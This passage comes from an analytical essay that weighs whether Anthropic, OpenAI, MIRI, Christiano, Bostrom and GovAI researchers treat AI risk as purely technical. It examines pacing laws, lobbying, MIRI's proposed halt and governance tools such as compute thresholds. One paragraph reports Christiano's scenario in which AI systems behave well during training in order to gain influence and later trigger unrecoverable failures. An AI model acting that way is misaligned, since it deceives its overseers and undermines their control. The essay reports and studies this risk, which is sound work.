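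1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes agreement difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

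Two of the three steps are diplomacy or industrial policy, so the plan does take politics into account. But their main purpose is to give engineers time. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted that time for better operations, alignment, interpretability, and more testing. This somewhat supports a mild form of the sufficiency charge, because the plan uses politics largely to get the technical work finished. The support is limited, since Amodei also wanted time for public deliberation and named economic disruption and misuse among the risks.

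### Has Anthropic told legislators to wait?

The ordering charge fits Anthropic's past better than its present. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 the company thought laws written in advance would probably miss the real dangers and burden developers needlessly. It therefore supported only transparency laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make developers disclose their safety procedures. He now wants binding rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control and help with biological weapons, and the government could block a release.

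Anthropic was waiting for evidence about the dangers, not for alignment to succeed. In the meantime, it favoured transparency, including the rule on reporting critical safety incidents that Ingrid, the invented institute head, failed to ask for. To support the ordering charge, a critic would have to show that a testing law was feasible in 2024 and that its absence did harm.

Amodei's essay partly supports that critic. He writes that AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the years Congress can take to pass a law. He also expects that governments may need much tougher measures, perhaps soon, if models come to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes. Yet he advises against acting on those measures too early. If legislation is as slow as he says, governments should draft the tougher law before anyone needs it. He does want them to lay the foundations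 now, but he doesn't make clear how much of the work that would include.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction. It published a blueprint for a federal framework, and Reuters reported in September that it was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. A reviewer for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the blueprint's duties have to come in a certain order, and that OpenAI doesn't say what must come first. Audits and severe-risk evaluations, which matter most, can't begin until other things are in place. A company can therefore sincerely ask for these rules and not have to obey them for years. Whether the ordering charge applies depends on whether the company also helps to put those other things in place.

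### Fourteen days and ninety

At the end of November the proposals became more exact. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, gives the details:

- Developers assess a model's risks before they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
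- A government agency, or a third party that the government authorises, tests and audits models. If a model poses unacceptable risks, the authorities can block its release, training or internal use.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
- A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor.
- Safety and security standards rise with a model's capabilities, and authorities can halt training if a company falls short.

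The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. It gives researchers time to study a new model before it helps design the next one. The rule addresses the race directly because it would apply to every frontier company at once. A legal power to halt training also goes well beyond what one would expect from people who think work on institutions can wait.

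The steps Anthropic took on its own were smaller. It postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, with more than a hundred to follow. It also adopted a waiting period, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported as 14 days. The transfers show that the company takes the technical problem seriously, but they wouldn't satisfy a critic who makes the priority charge, because the staff moved from one kind of technical work to another.

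Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, compared the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check when the training run was due to start or when it actually starts. The post also points out that Anthropic had disclosed a delay to investors in October, before its shares began trading on 19 November, and presented it as safety leadership only afterwards.

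Anthropic and OpenAI both promised full employee-like access to embedded evaluators, who were supposed to solve the checking problem. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi judged that neither company had provided it, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

A company that fears losing its lead will accept more restraint under a law that binds its rivals than it will impose on itself, so the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 isn't hypocrisy in itself. But by the same reasoning, calling for such a law demands little of the company until one passes. By September the White House had obtained only a voluntary accord from six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, on internal controls and outside audits.

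### Does a technical framing suit the companies?

Casper attributes the companies' emphasis on alignment to self-interest. He writes that they admit AI could be catastrophic but mostly present the danger as a technical one, which they propose to solve by building and aligning superintelligence themselves. If they succeed, they stand to gain trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions, so they benefit if the public fears the AI and not its makers. Amodei seems to accept part of this. Quartz notes that in another essay he called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap".

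A company's word is weaker evidence when the company benefits from the belief it is defending, so outsiders should look for evidence that would have been hard to fake. The belief may still be true. Drug companies, for example, profit from the belief that vaccines work, and vaccines do work. If Casper is right, we should expect companies to say little about regulation or to spend money to prevent it.

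Lobbying totals are a poor test of which version fits. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Anthropic declared $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million for the third quarter of 2026, a record for each. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, says that the leading AI companies are trying to limit regulation. But Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that a declaration of lobbying on a subject doesn't show which side the company took.

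Election spending is more informative, because the money went to groups with known positions. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares the two main networks in the 2026 midterms:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Backers include | Anthropic and Amodei | The investor Marc Andreessen |
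| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |
| Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

The success rates aren't comparable, since Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The relevant evidence is the spending, which counts heavily against the claim that Anthropic treats AI risk as a purely technical matter. It also weakens the priority charge against the company, but nobody can say by how much without a figure for its technical safety budget.

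OpenAI's record on regulation is mixed. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs "backed by OpenAI" as trying to block state AI rules. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) names the company's president, Greg Brockman, as a funder of Leading the Future, and reports that he and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. In September, the month OpenAI called for mandatory rules, Brockman withdrew from a further $25 million gift, according to a New York Times report relayed in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. His money isn't the company's, but it is relevant to what OpenAI's leaders think of regulation.

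National rules can also weaken regulation if they replace stricter state laws. Here Amodei has taken positions that could cost Anthropic money. According to thezvi, he wants states to be able to go further than federal law in most areas, and he thinks compliance should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes carelessly. A company looking only for legal cover would want the opposite. Lawfare reports that certain provisions of the laws Anthropic supported in California and New York apply only to firms with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Those provisions mainly burden companies like Anthropic, though startups dispute that the threshold spares them.

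Critics also reply that the appeals for regulation are themselves self-interested. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the view that the September essay was a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. This may be true, but if both silence about regulation and requests for it count as signs of self-interest, no conduct could refute the charge. It is more useful to look at particular measures. OpenAI's discussions with Congress and federal agencies included antitrust protection for competitors that share information, according to Infobae. Rivals need some such protection to agree on a slower pace, but they would also need it to run a cartel. Amodei himself recommends coordinated pacing partly because developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

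Casper's argument still mostly holds on whether these companies should be building such systems at all. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. He has considered the question, so he hasn't fallen into the solutionism trap of never asking it. But the decision to stop would belong to a company whose income depends on continuing. He proposes a legal power to halt training, which would give part of the decision to a public authority, but Anthropic decides for itself until a legislature creates that power.

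## Which version fits independent theorists?

Which version fits depends on the year as well as on the theorist. MIRI campaigns for a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence and wants governments, rather than companies, to make that decision, so the complaint that AI safety ignores politics fits it poorly. But from 2013 to 2020 MIRI worked mainly on mathematics and engineering, and in 2008 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that halting a technology usually required an impossible degree of agreement.

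### One careful project

Yudkowsky (2008) made the early case for technical work in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He sorted ways of reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one capable, well-funded group, a majoritarian strategy needs most people, and a unanimous strategy fails if anyone defects. He thought raising a hundred million dollars was vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

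Whether a local strategy could work depended on Yudkowsky's forecast that AI would become much more intelligent in a sudden jump, so that the first system past some threshold would settle the future for everyone. If he was right, a law that most developers obeyed would not help, because a single defector could cause a global catastrophe. But one group that built a "Friendly" AI first would have succeeded on everyone's behalf. He also discussed laws that would make researchers report their safety strategies or penalise them for damage, and thought such laws might be useful if no single AI could do that much harm.

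The denial charge doesn't fit Yudkowsky, because he had considered politics and judged it too slow. The sufficiency charge fits him much better. He wrote that people needed to get Friendly AI right only "in one place and one time", provided they did so before anyone built AI to a lower standard. He also presumed that a Friendly AI with advanced nanotechnology could solve any problem that can be solved by creative thinking or moving atoms around, which leaves institutions little to do afterwards. Some theorists hoped that the first group with an aligned AI could end the danger with a single act, such as using it to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one.

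Five years later, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, explained their plans to three sceptical visitors, including Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. The transcript is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, from October 2013. Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't handling the problem and he didn't expect that to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it".

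MIRI researched the mathematical foundations of alignment. One problem was how a system that rewrites its own code can keep its original purpose. Any rewrite might permanently distort the system's goals, and Yudkowsky doubted that tests on a weaker version would reveal much about a superintelligent one. MIRI held workshops on questions like this and looked for people who could answer them. Yudkowsky described the community he was gathering as one that would do research more than influence other people.

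Muehlhauser had switched his focus from strategy to technical research at the start of 2013. He expected nobody else to do the technical work, while other groups had taken over the strategic research and community-building that had occupied MIRI for most of its history. He also thought that technical problems attracted the most capable people, and he wanted those people to then think about strategy. He was starting a reading group for them on a draft of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

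This was a reasonable division of labour if the other groups were doing enough. But one of the visitors, Jacob Steinhardt, pointed out that MIRI's approach of designing an AI for safety from the ground up took less technical work than making safety methods that developers could add later, but much more outreach. Yudkowsky had little hope of handing useful results to a careless project shortly before it finished. He wanted a project that was far more worried about safety than any he could see. MIRI's plan therefore depended on AI developers changing their behaviour, while most of its effort went into mathematics. The priority charge is easier to make against MIRI in these years than in any later period.

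### Bostrom and Christiano on competition

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, discussed rivalry between AI projects at some length in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading guide, summarises his argument. If several projects are close to success and the first stands to gain a lot, each may sacrifice safety to improve its chance of winning. Collaboration would make the projects safer and slow them down, which would give everyone else time to respond. Bostrom also expected it to reduce the damage from conflict, spread ideas about safety and distribute the benefits more fairly.

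This argument undermines the sufficiency view. In a close enough race, a developer cannot win while using any safety method that slows development or reduces performance. Someone could then solve the alignment problem, and every leading project could still ignore the solution. Collaboration takes up only part of one chapter out of fifteen, and a critic might cite this in reply, but a page count is weak evidence even for the priority charge.

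Paul Christiano gave competition a larger role. He worked at OpenAI when he published *What failure looks like* in March 2019, so he counts as an independent theorist more for his influence on the theory than for his employer. Christiano (2019) pointed out that it is already easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, than goals they can't, such as less crime, and he argued that machine learning will widen the gap. A police force that relies on it might suppress complaints and hide its own failures, while companies increase their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Some countries might try to slow down, but they would fall behind economically and militarily.

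In the second half of the essay, training produces some AI systems that seek influence, because such systems behave well during training as a way to get it. They remain useful until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock sets off a chain of failures from which people can't recover. Christiano thought society might not respond in time, partly because precautions could be expensive without a good technical solution.

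Christiano could not have written this if he denied that AI risk is social and political. Yet he introduced the two stories as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", by which he meant getting a system to try to do what its operator wants. A critic could fairly say that the remedy is technical even though the causes are partly social. But Christiano did not claim that solving intent alignment would make everything go well, and his examples suggest that it might not, since a company's owners could tell an intent-aligned system to manipulate their customers.

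### MIRI turns to governments

MIRI began a new, engineering-heavy research programme in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its leader, wrote that the programme had "largely failed", and the organisation spent the next two years looking for a better plan. During 2023 it moved to policy and public communication. Its new chief executive explained the change the following January (Bourgon, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*).

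Malo Bourgon's two reasons were that MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hope that warnings could move governments. GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and in a poll that autumn the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years. Meanwhile, the public had paid attention to such warnings. Yudkowsky's article for *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Bourgon took part in a Senate forum, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking everyone how likely they thought doomsday was. In his written statement, Bourgon asked for "robust global checks on AI development".

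According to the strategy update, MIRI had until recently put much more hope in alignment than in an international agreement, even though alignment research had made little progress, because the difficulties of enforcing an agreement were obvious. Bourgon still thought political efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but he thought every other plan he knew of was worse. Such a comparison can reverse even if no one ever thought politics irrelevant. Suppose, with invented figures, that MIRI had once given alignment research a 10% chance of success and a treaty 1%, and later changed these to 1% and 3%. The treaty would then be the better bet, though still a poor one.

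MIRI may have misjudged those odds for years. Its surprise at the public's reaction suggests that it had underestimated people, and the FAR AI interviewees similarly remember the field dismissing governance as a dead end. But the reaction came after ChatGPT had made AI familiar, and the same campaign in 2013 might have met with indifference. Anyone who makes the priority charge against the old MIRI has to argue that political work would have achieved more at the time, which is harder than showing that the research failed.

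Opponents of the change reversed the priority charge, objecting that MIRI was putting political work ahead of technical research. In a dissenting note to the update, one staff member argued that research remained MIRI's comparative advantage and wanted more technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would succeed only in discouraging people from technical research.

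MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) confirmed that public communication and policy were now its "top priority". In May, MIRI followed with a communications strategy for convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI feared that ordinary coalition politics would reduce a law to an ineffective compromise. It expected governments to pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they understood that misaligned systems smarter than humans would kill everyone.

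This is a rather intellectual view of politics, but there is a good argument behind it. A government that is certain the first superintelligence will kill its makers has nothing to gain from building it first, so if every government believed this, none would have a reason to race. But a government that puts the danger at one in ten and expects a rival to go ahead anyway may still prefer to win. An agreement therefore needs both a shared understanding of the danger and some way for each side to check that the others have stopped.

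MIRI has been working on that part too. In 2024 it started a technical AI governance programme. The programme's 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, proposes an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work on demand. The same team drafted an international agreement. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. In its online supplement (*Can a technology really be stopped?*), they explain that governments would have to ensure nobody used AI chips to develop more capable AI. Better verification would allow more harmless AI services to continue, making a halt less disruptive. They would exempt medical AI if it had adequate oversight and stayed narrow enough.

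MIRI has kept up the campaign. In May, MIRI (2026) called catastrophe the most likely result of building superhuman AI by present methods, and pointed to widespread calls for an international agreement against it. According to MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), Bourgon was due to debate a ban on superintelligence at Yale, but the event became a conversation because his opponent's travel was delayed. Neither the denial charge nor the priority charge fits an organisation that spends its time this way.

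### What "until" commits MIRI to

On its "About" page, MIRI says the only reasonable response is to halt all work on AI "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Großmann (2026) quotes this sentence in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* as evidence that even prominent critics of AI development see alignment as the central solution. He reads MIRI as believing that people can solve alignment "once and for all" and then safely resume development.

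Taken literally, MIRI's sentence means that people should not build while alignment remains unsolved. This makes a solution necessary, but MIRI did not write "safely resume", so the sentence does not imply that building will be safe once alignment is solved. Similarly, a doctor who tells a patient not to drive until the cast comes off has not promised that he will drive well without it or that the roads won't be icy.

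Großmann's reading is understandable. A patient told not to drive until his cast is off will assume that he may drive once it is, with no further conditions. Readers of MIRI's sentence will likewise assume that development may resume once researchers have solved alignment. But allowing development to resume doesn't imply that the outcome will be safe, since someone could lift the ban and still expect wars, coups or extreme inequality to need separate remedies. The word "until" therefore doesn't establish the sufficiency charge.

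MIRI's other statements help to show what it had in mind:

| Date | Statement | Condition for going ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Bourgon, to the Senate forum | A broad scientific consensus that people fully understand the relevant phenomena and can proceed safely |
| January 2024 | *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* | A drastic change in humanity's understanding, and enough security to keep the systems from malicious or incautious people |
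| April 2024 | MIRI, newsletter | Enough time for the world to find a realistic path forward |
| May 2024 | MIRI, communications strategy | Knowledge of how to build the systems safely |
| 2025 | *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk |
| 2026 | MIRI, "About" page | A solution to the alignment problem |

The January 2024 statement is the most informative because it joins two conditions with "and". If MIRI had thought that understanding AI was enough, it would not have needed to add that malicious or incautious people must be unable to get hold of the systems. That counts against the sufficiency charge, and the "About" page is too short to show that MIRI has changed its mind. In December of that year, MIRI (2024) also wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments made an international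 effort to suspend frontier research. It apparently considers both political action and a technical solution necessary.

Großmann has a fair complaint about emphasis. A newcomer who reads only the "About" page will find a technical condition for ending the halt and no political one. By contrast, tens of thousands of people signed a call in late 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until there is both strong public support and a scientific consensus on safety. None of the conditions in the table requires public consent, and none settles who should direct the systems when building resumes.

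### What is left for technology to do

The theorists disagree about what politics should accomplish. Bostrom hoped that collaboration would let the builders proceed more slowly and carefully. Christiano warned about unilateral restraint, describing a world in which any country that slows down alone falls behind as its rivals grow. MIRI argues that everyone must stop together. A critic who attributes one attitude to all three is probably thinking of their shared interest in alignment and overlooking their political differences.

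MIRI's staff also differ about what should follow a halt. According to a footnote in the strategy update, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. They would rather people first enhance human intelligence, for instance by "uploading" (running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer), and let the smarter people work out alignment. This is close to a reversal for Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2008 that he did not expect enhancement to arrive in time, and that it would be unwise to neglect Friendly AI in the hope that augmented humans would do better.

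The plan makes very large political demands. One reader of the update thought uploading was many decades away, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also allows for decades of research before it is safe to resume development. A halt that long would have to survive many elections, changes of regime and improvements in hardware, and every country with advanced chips would have to enforce it throughout. If the institutions failed before the research was finished, the technical plan would fail too.

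But the main purpose of politics in this plan is to allow time for a lasting solution that is still technological. The plan resembles Amodei's reason for slowing down, but with a much longer delay and different researchers. The footnote even presents enhancement as a way to avoid a governance problem. Regulators might find it hard to tell when AI had become safe enough to continue, whereas enhancement would be less risky and its success easier to recognise. Enhancement is the most solutionist part of MIRI's current thinking, and it fits Sætra and Selinger's definition of techno-solutionism, which they meant for plans that welcome large changes in how people live.

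Another reader of the update saw the political gap, arguing that people are fairly safe from one another only because no one is vastly more powerful than the rest, and that even a kind person might destroy everyone by accident after becoming superintelligent. A defender of uploading suggested copying many people with varied values and enhancing them slowly, so that none got too far ahead. But someone would have to choose those people, set the pace and stop anyone who exceeded it. A mild form of the ordering charge therefore still applies to Yudkowsky and Soares. They want strong institutions before anyone builds superintelligence, but their published plan contains much less about the institutions that would govern whoever becomes superintelligent first.

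## Which version fits effective-altruist governance researchers?

The denial charge fails against governance researchers because they study institutions professionally. The sufficiency charge is nearly as weak, since their best-known texts describe several catastrophes that aligned AI would not prevent. Critics still complain that these researchers value governance mainly as a way to gain time for alignment or enforce model tests, that they reduce policy to technical instruments, and that a closed circle of experts makes the decisions. The complaint about technical instruments comes closest to a fair charge of solutionism. It amounts to a priority charge within governance work, because it concerns which parts of politics these researchers study.

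The clearest example of the group is the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Its early funders included Open Philanthropy, according to its *Annual Report 2018*. No single text can represent everyone in the field. *Advanced AI governance* (2023), a literature review, found that the field still lacked clarity about its own research programmes.

### Four catastrophes

Allan Dafoe, then director of GovAI at Oxford, set out the field's questions in *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda for people who prioritise extreme risks, including many effective altruists. In his division, AI safety covers the technical questions of how to build AI, and AI governance covers the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. He named four sources of catastrophe. The last column of the table is an inference from his descriptions.

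| Source | How AI contributes | Would AI that obeys its operators prevent it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust totalitarianism | Lie detection, autonomous weapons and constant surveillance shift power from the public to leaders | No, since obedient systems are what such leaders need |
| War between great powers | A first-strike advantage tempts a state to attack, or a crisis escalates faster than people can manage | No |
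| Misaligned superhuman AI | Systems don't fully share human values, and racing developers skimp on safety | Yes |
| Value erosion | Competitors repeatedly give up what they care about in order to keep up | No |

Dafoe then wrote that building the right institutions is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with these risks, which looks like the reverse of the sufficiency view. An institution could forbid anyone to build the system until somebody finds a safe method, and pay for the search, so the claim could survive a technical researcher's objection that no institution can enforce a method nobody has found. The claim is also nearly true by definition, because institutions that failed to control the risks would hardly be the right ones.

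The idea of structural risk comes from the same circle. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that people who sort AI risks into misuse and accidents look only at the last step before the harm. One example is the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

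More and better engineers might have helped, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe explicitly rejected the sufficiency view. They concluded that technical changes "are not sufficient by themselves" and that someone also has to change the incentives, usually through regulation and legal liability.

### Does governance only buy time?

Dafoe's later work gives some support to the complaint about buying time. Dafoe (2020) explained how governance research might do good in *AI Governance*, an essay that shares its main title with the agenda. He wrote that managing competition and working on safety are sometimes substitutes, so progress on either lowers the burden on the other. If rivals slow down, for instance, engineers have longer to finish their safety work. Someone who fears only a misaligned superintelligence might value governance for little besides this extra time, and Dafoe said that many longtermists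 come to the field thinking mainly about superintelligence.

But he wrote the essay partly to broaden that view. He wanted more attention to how AI, as a general-purpose technology like electricity, can do great harm through ordinary politics and economics. Better sensors might expose a country's nuclear forces to a first strike, for example, and cheap surveillance might keep a dictator in power. Dafoe compared such indirect causes to smoking, since policies that reduce smoking can do more against cancer than money spent on chemotherapy. He also described the problem of deciding who controls a superintelligence and how to share what it produces, which he called constitution design. This problem remains after alignment succeeds, so governance that only bought time for alignment would not solve it.

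One way to test the complaint on more recent work is to ask which governance projects would lose their purpose if researchers solved alignment tomorrow. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes several that wouldn't. One team estimated that language models could directly affect an average of 17% of the tasks done by an American company's workforce, or 47% if companies partly built the models into their other software. Another found that data centres cost about the same in the United States and the United Arab Emirates.

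A third team studied AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as making phone calls or buying goods. They pointed out that alignment techniques can't assure other people that a human will be held accountable when a user tells an agent to break the law. Their proposals included ways to tie an agent to an identifiable user. Seth Lazar, a member of the team, and Alondra Nelson had criticised the "prevailing technical agenda" two years earlier.

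Much of the work on model tests would also still be needed if alignment were solved. GovAI's researchers study tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a perfectly obedient model might be more useful to a terrorist than an unreliable one. Enforcing such tests is therefore different from advancing alignment. If the complaint that governance work only buys time for alignment research were true, that work would be a form of solutionism, since institutions would matter only as support for a technical fix. The complaint fits some individuals, and it fits Amodei's plan or MIRI's proposed halt better than GovAI.

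### Thresholds and evaluations

The complaint about technical instruments is harder to dismiss. Two that come up constantly are compute thresholds and evaluations. A compute threshold applies a rule to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers can estimate how much computation a model will need before training begins, so a regulator can tell which models the rule covers before anyone has tested them. An evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can explain how to synthesise a virus.

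Both instruments need a good deal of interpretation. GovAI researchers forecast how many models would exceed various thresholds through 2028, because a rule meant for a few companies may end up covering many. They also examined developers who modify other companies' models, and the trend towards using more computation to answer each question, which might let a company get a more capable system while keeping its training run below the threshold.

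Luca Righetti, a GovAI researcher, showed how much someone has to add to an evaluation's results to estimate the danger. He combined historical cases with forecasts and experts' estimates. He estimated that if AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters reached similar central estimates, though all of the forecasts were very uncertain. The estimates depend mostly on assumptions about attackers, which cannot be derived from testing the model.

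Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, warned in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023) that policy made in the name of safety could become a "techno-bureaucracy" of audits and evaluations. He drew on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account of the Truman administration, which promised Black Americans protection from "lawless violence". Reformers then modernised police procedure, and found it harder to object to violence that followed the procedure. Chen fears that activists will likewise be able to ask whether a company completed its audit, but not whether it should be collecting so much data or weakening its workers.

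Chen makes two complaints. The first, that policy neglects data collection and the power of workers, is about political economy, meaning who owns, profits and bargains. A government could neglect these matters without using any technical instrument. The second, that routine audits crowd out larger reforms, is closer to solutionism and resembles Morozov's worry about quick fixes. Chen directed both complaints at American and British policy and at the wider "existential risk" community, so applying them to GovAI requires separate evidence.

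A compute threshold isn't a technological fix in Sætra and Selinger's sense, because their definition requires a remedy to make only minimal use of political power, and a law with a threshold relies on the state's power to punish. The threshold only determines whom the law covers, much as engine size may determine how much tax a driver owes. Using a technical measurement this way doesn't make a law solutionist. Such a law becomes solutionist when officials treat a passed test as proof that the social problem is under control.

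The range of research also counts against the word "reduce". GovAI's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) lists work on antitrust law and on the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to promise to share any enormous profits. Between January and April 2026, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) published work on law and the role of investors as well as on verifying how factories make computer chips. GovAI's call for research fellows that August, reproduced in Fundit's *GOVAI Research Fellows*, listed economics and geopolitics alongside risk management and technical governance.

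### What experts wanted from companies in 2023

A survey by GovAI staff gives a more detailed, though dated, picture of what this group asked for. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. About half of the 51 respondents worked at such companies, so the statements, which GovAI staff chose, are better evidence about governance researchers than the answers are.

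On a narrow count, 35 of the 50 statements are organisational, in that they concern who makes decisions, who checks them and who has to know. The other 15 are technical and concern testing, training, monitoring, restricting or securing a model. Counting risk assessments, pauses, release decisions and scrutiny by outside researchers as technical raises the technical total to 26. Either way, the list includes many tasks that a model test can't do, such as appointing a chief risk officer or checking the backgrounds of board members.

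The respondents' enthusiasm was more technical than the list. On the narrow count, seven of the ten statements with the highest average support are technical, compared with one of the bottom ten. A selection shows the pattern:

| What companies should do | Type (narrow count) | Share who agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | Technical | 98% |
| Commission outside audits of models | Technical | 98% |
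| Assess risks before deployment | Organisational | 98% |
| Have a risk committee on the board | Organisational | 81% |
| Register large training runs with a government | Organisational | 78% |
| Notify a government before deployment | Organisational | 73% |
| Notify people whom a model will harm | Organisational | 56% |
| Notify other AI companies before deployment | Organisational | 42% |

This gives modest support to the claim that experts prefer technical instruments. The support is only modest because even the least popular statement had more supporters than opponents, and many respondents said they didn't know or had no view. Schuett and colleagues suspected that some were unsure which government body should register training runs. They also thought the abstract wording had raised agreement with all the statements, since it is easier to support audits in general than a particular audit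 with a date and a price. The statements also leave out taxes, competition law and bans.

### What a law can enforce

A defender of thresholds and evaluations can reply that a law needs something an inspector can check. Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed what it takes to create a norm: a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the line, technical means to monitor the line, and political means to punish those who cross it. Without monitoring, enforcers would punish nobody or the wrong people. If two countries agree to limit training runs, for example, each will want a way to detect large runs in the other before restraining its own companies.

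The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who is outside the group, makes a similar point in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), where she argues against letting the risk of extinction dominate AI safety. She thinks legislators can write rules against specific, observable failures without settling whether superintelligence will kill everyone. Societies can agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits, even if they may never agree on the probability of extinction. Safety advocates have backed frontier AI laws, including the Californian bill that Dan Hendrycks helped to draft, according to Pi.

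The reply justifies using measurable instruments, but it doesn't show that they are enough. Courts also enforce duties that can't be quantified, such as the duty to take reasonable care. GovAI's own researchers have recommended a flexible, principles-based regulator for Britain and called close supervision of AI developers promising. So a government that wants to limit the power of AI companies isn't confined to what model tests can detect.

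Governance researchers may also drift towards what they can measure. In his agenda, Dafoe advised them to prefer questions that are important, neglected and tractable, and he thought a question more likely to be tractable if it could "reduce to resolvable questions of fact". That favours asking how many models will exceed a threshold by 2028 over asking how much power one company should have. Researchers could apply this advice sensibly each time and still write many papers on thresholds and few on ownership.

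That would be a bias in what the field studies, and bracketing would excuse it only if someone else took up the neglected questions. The survey and the lists of topics suggest such a bias, but a proper test would require counting the field's policy proposals by the problem each one addresses.

### Who decides?

Dafoe's 2020 essay is also good evidence for the complaint about closed expertise. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of governance research comes not from its written answers but mainly from building a field, for instance by training junior researchers and giving prestige to people with thoughtful views on long-term risk.

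Dafoe expected any early blueprint for controlling AI to fail, and he used the history of nuclear weapons to explain why. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, but he couldn't have foreseen the espionage, misunderstandings and personal quarrels that would affect the attempt at international control in 1945 and 1946. Dafoe preferred to have experts ready to adapt their plans, with "trusted access" to the people in power.

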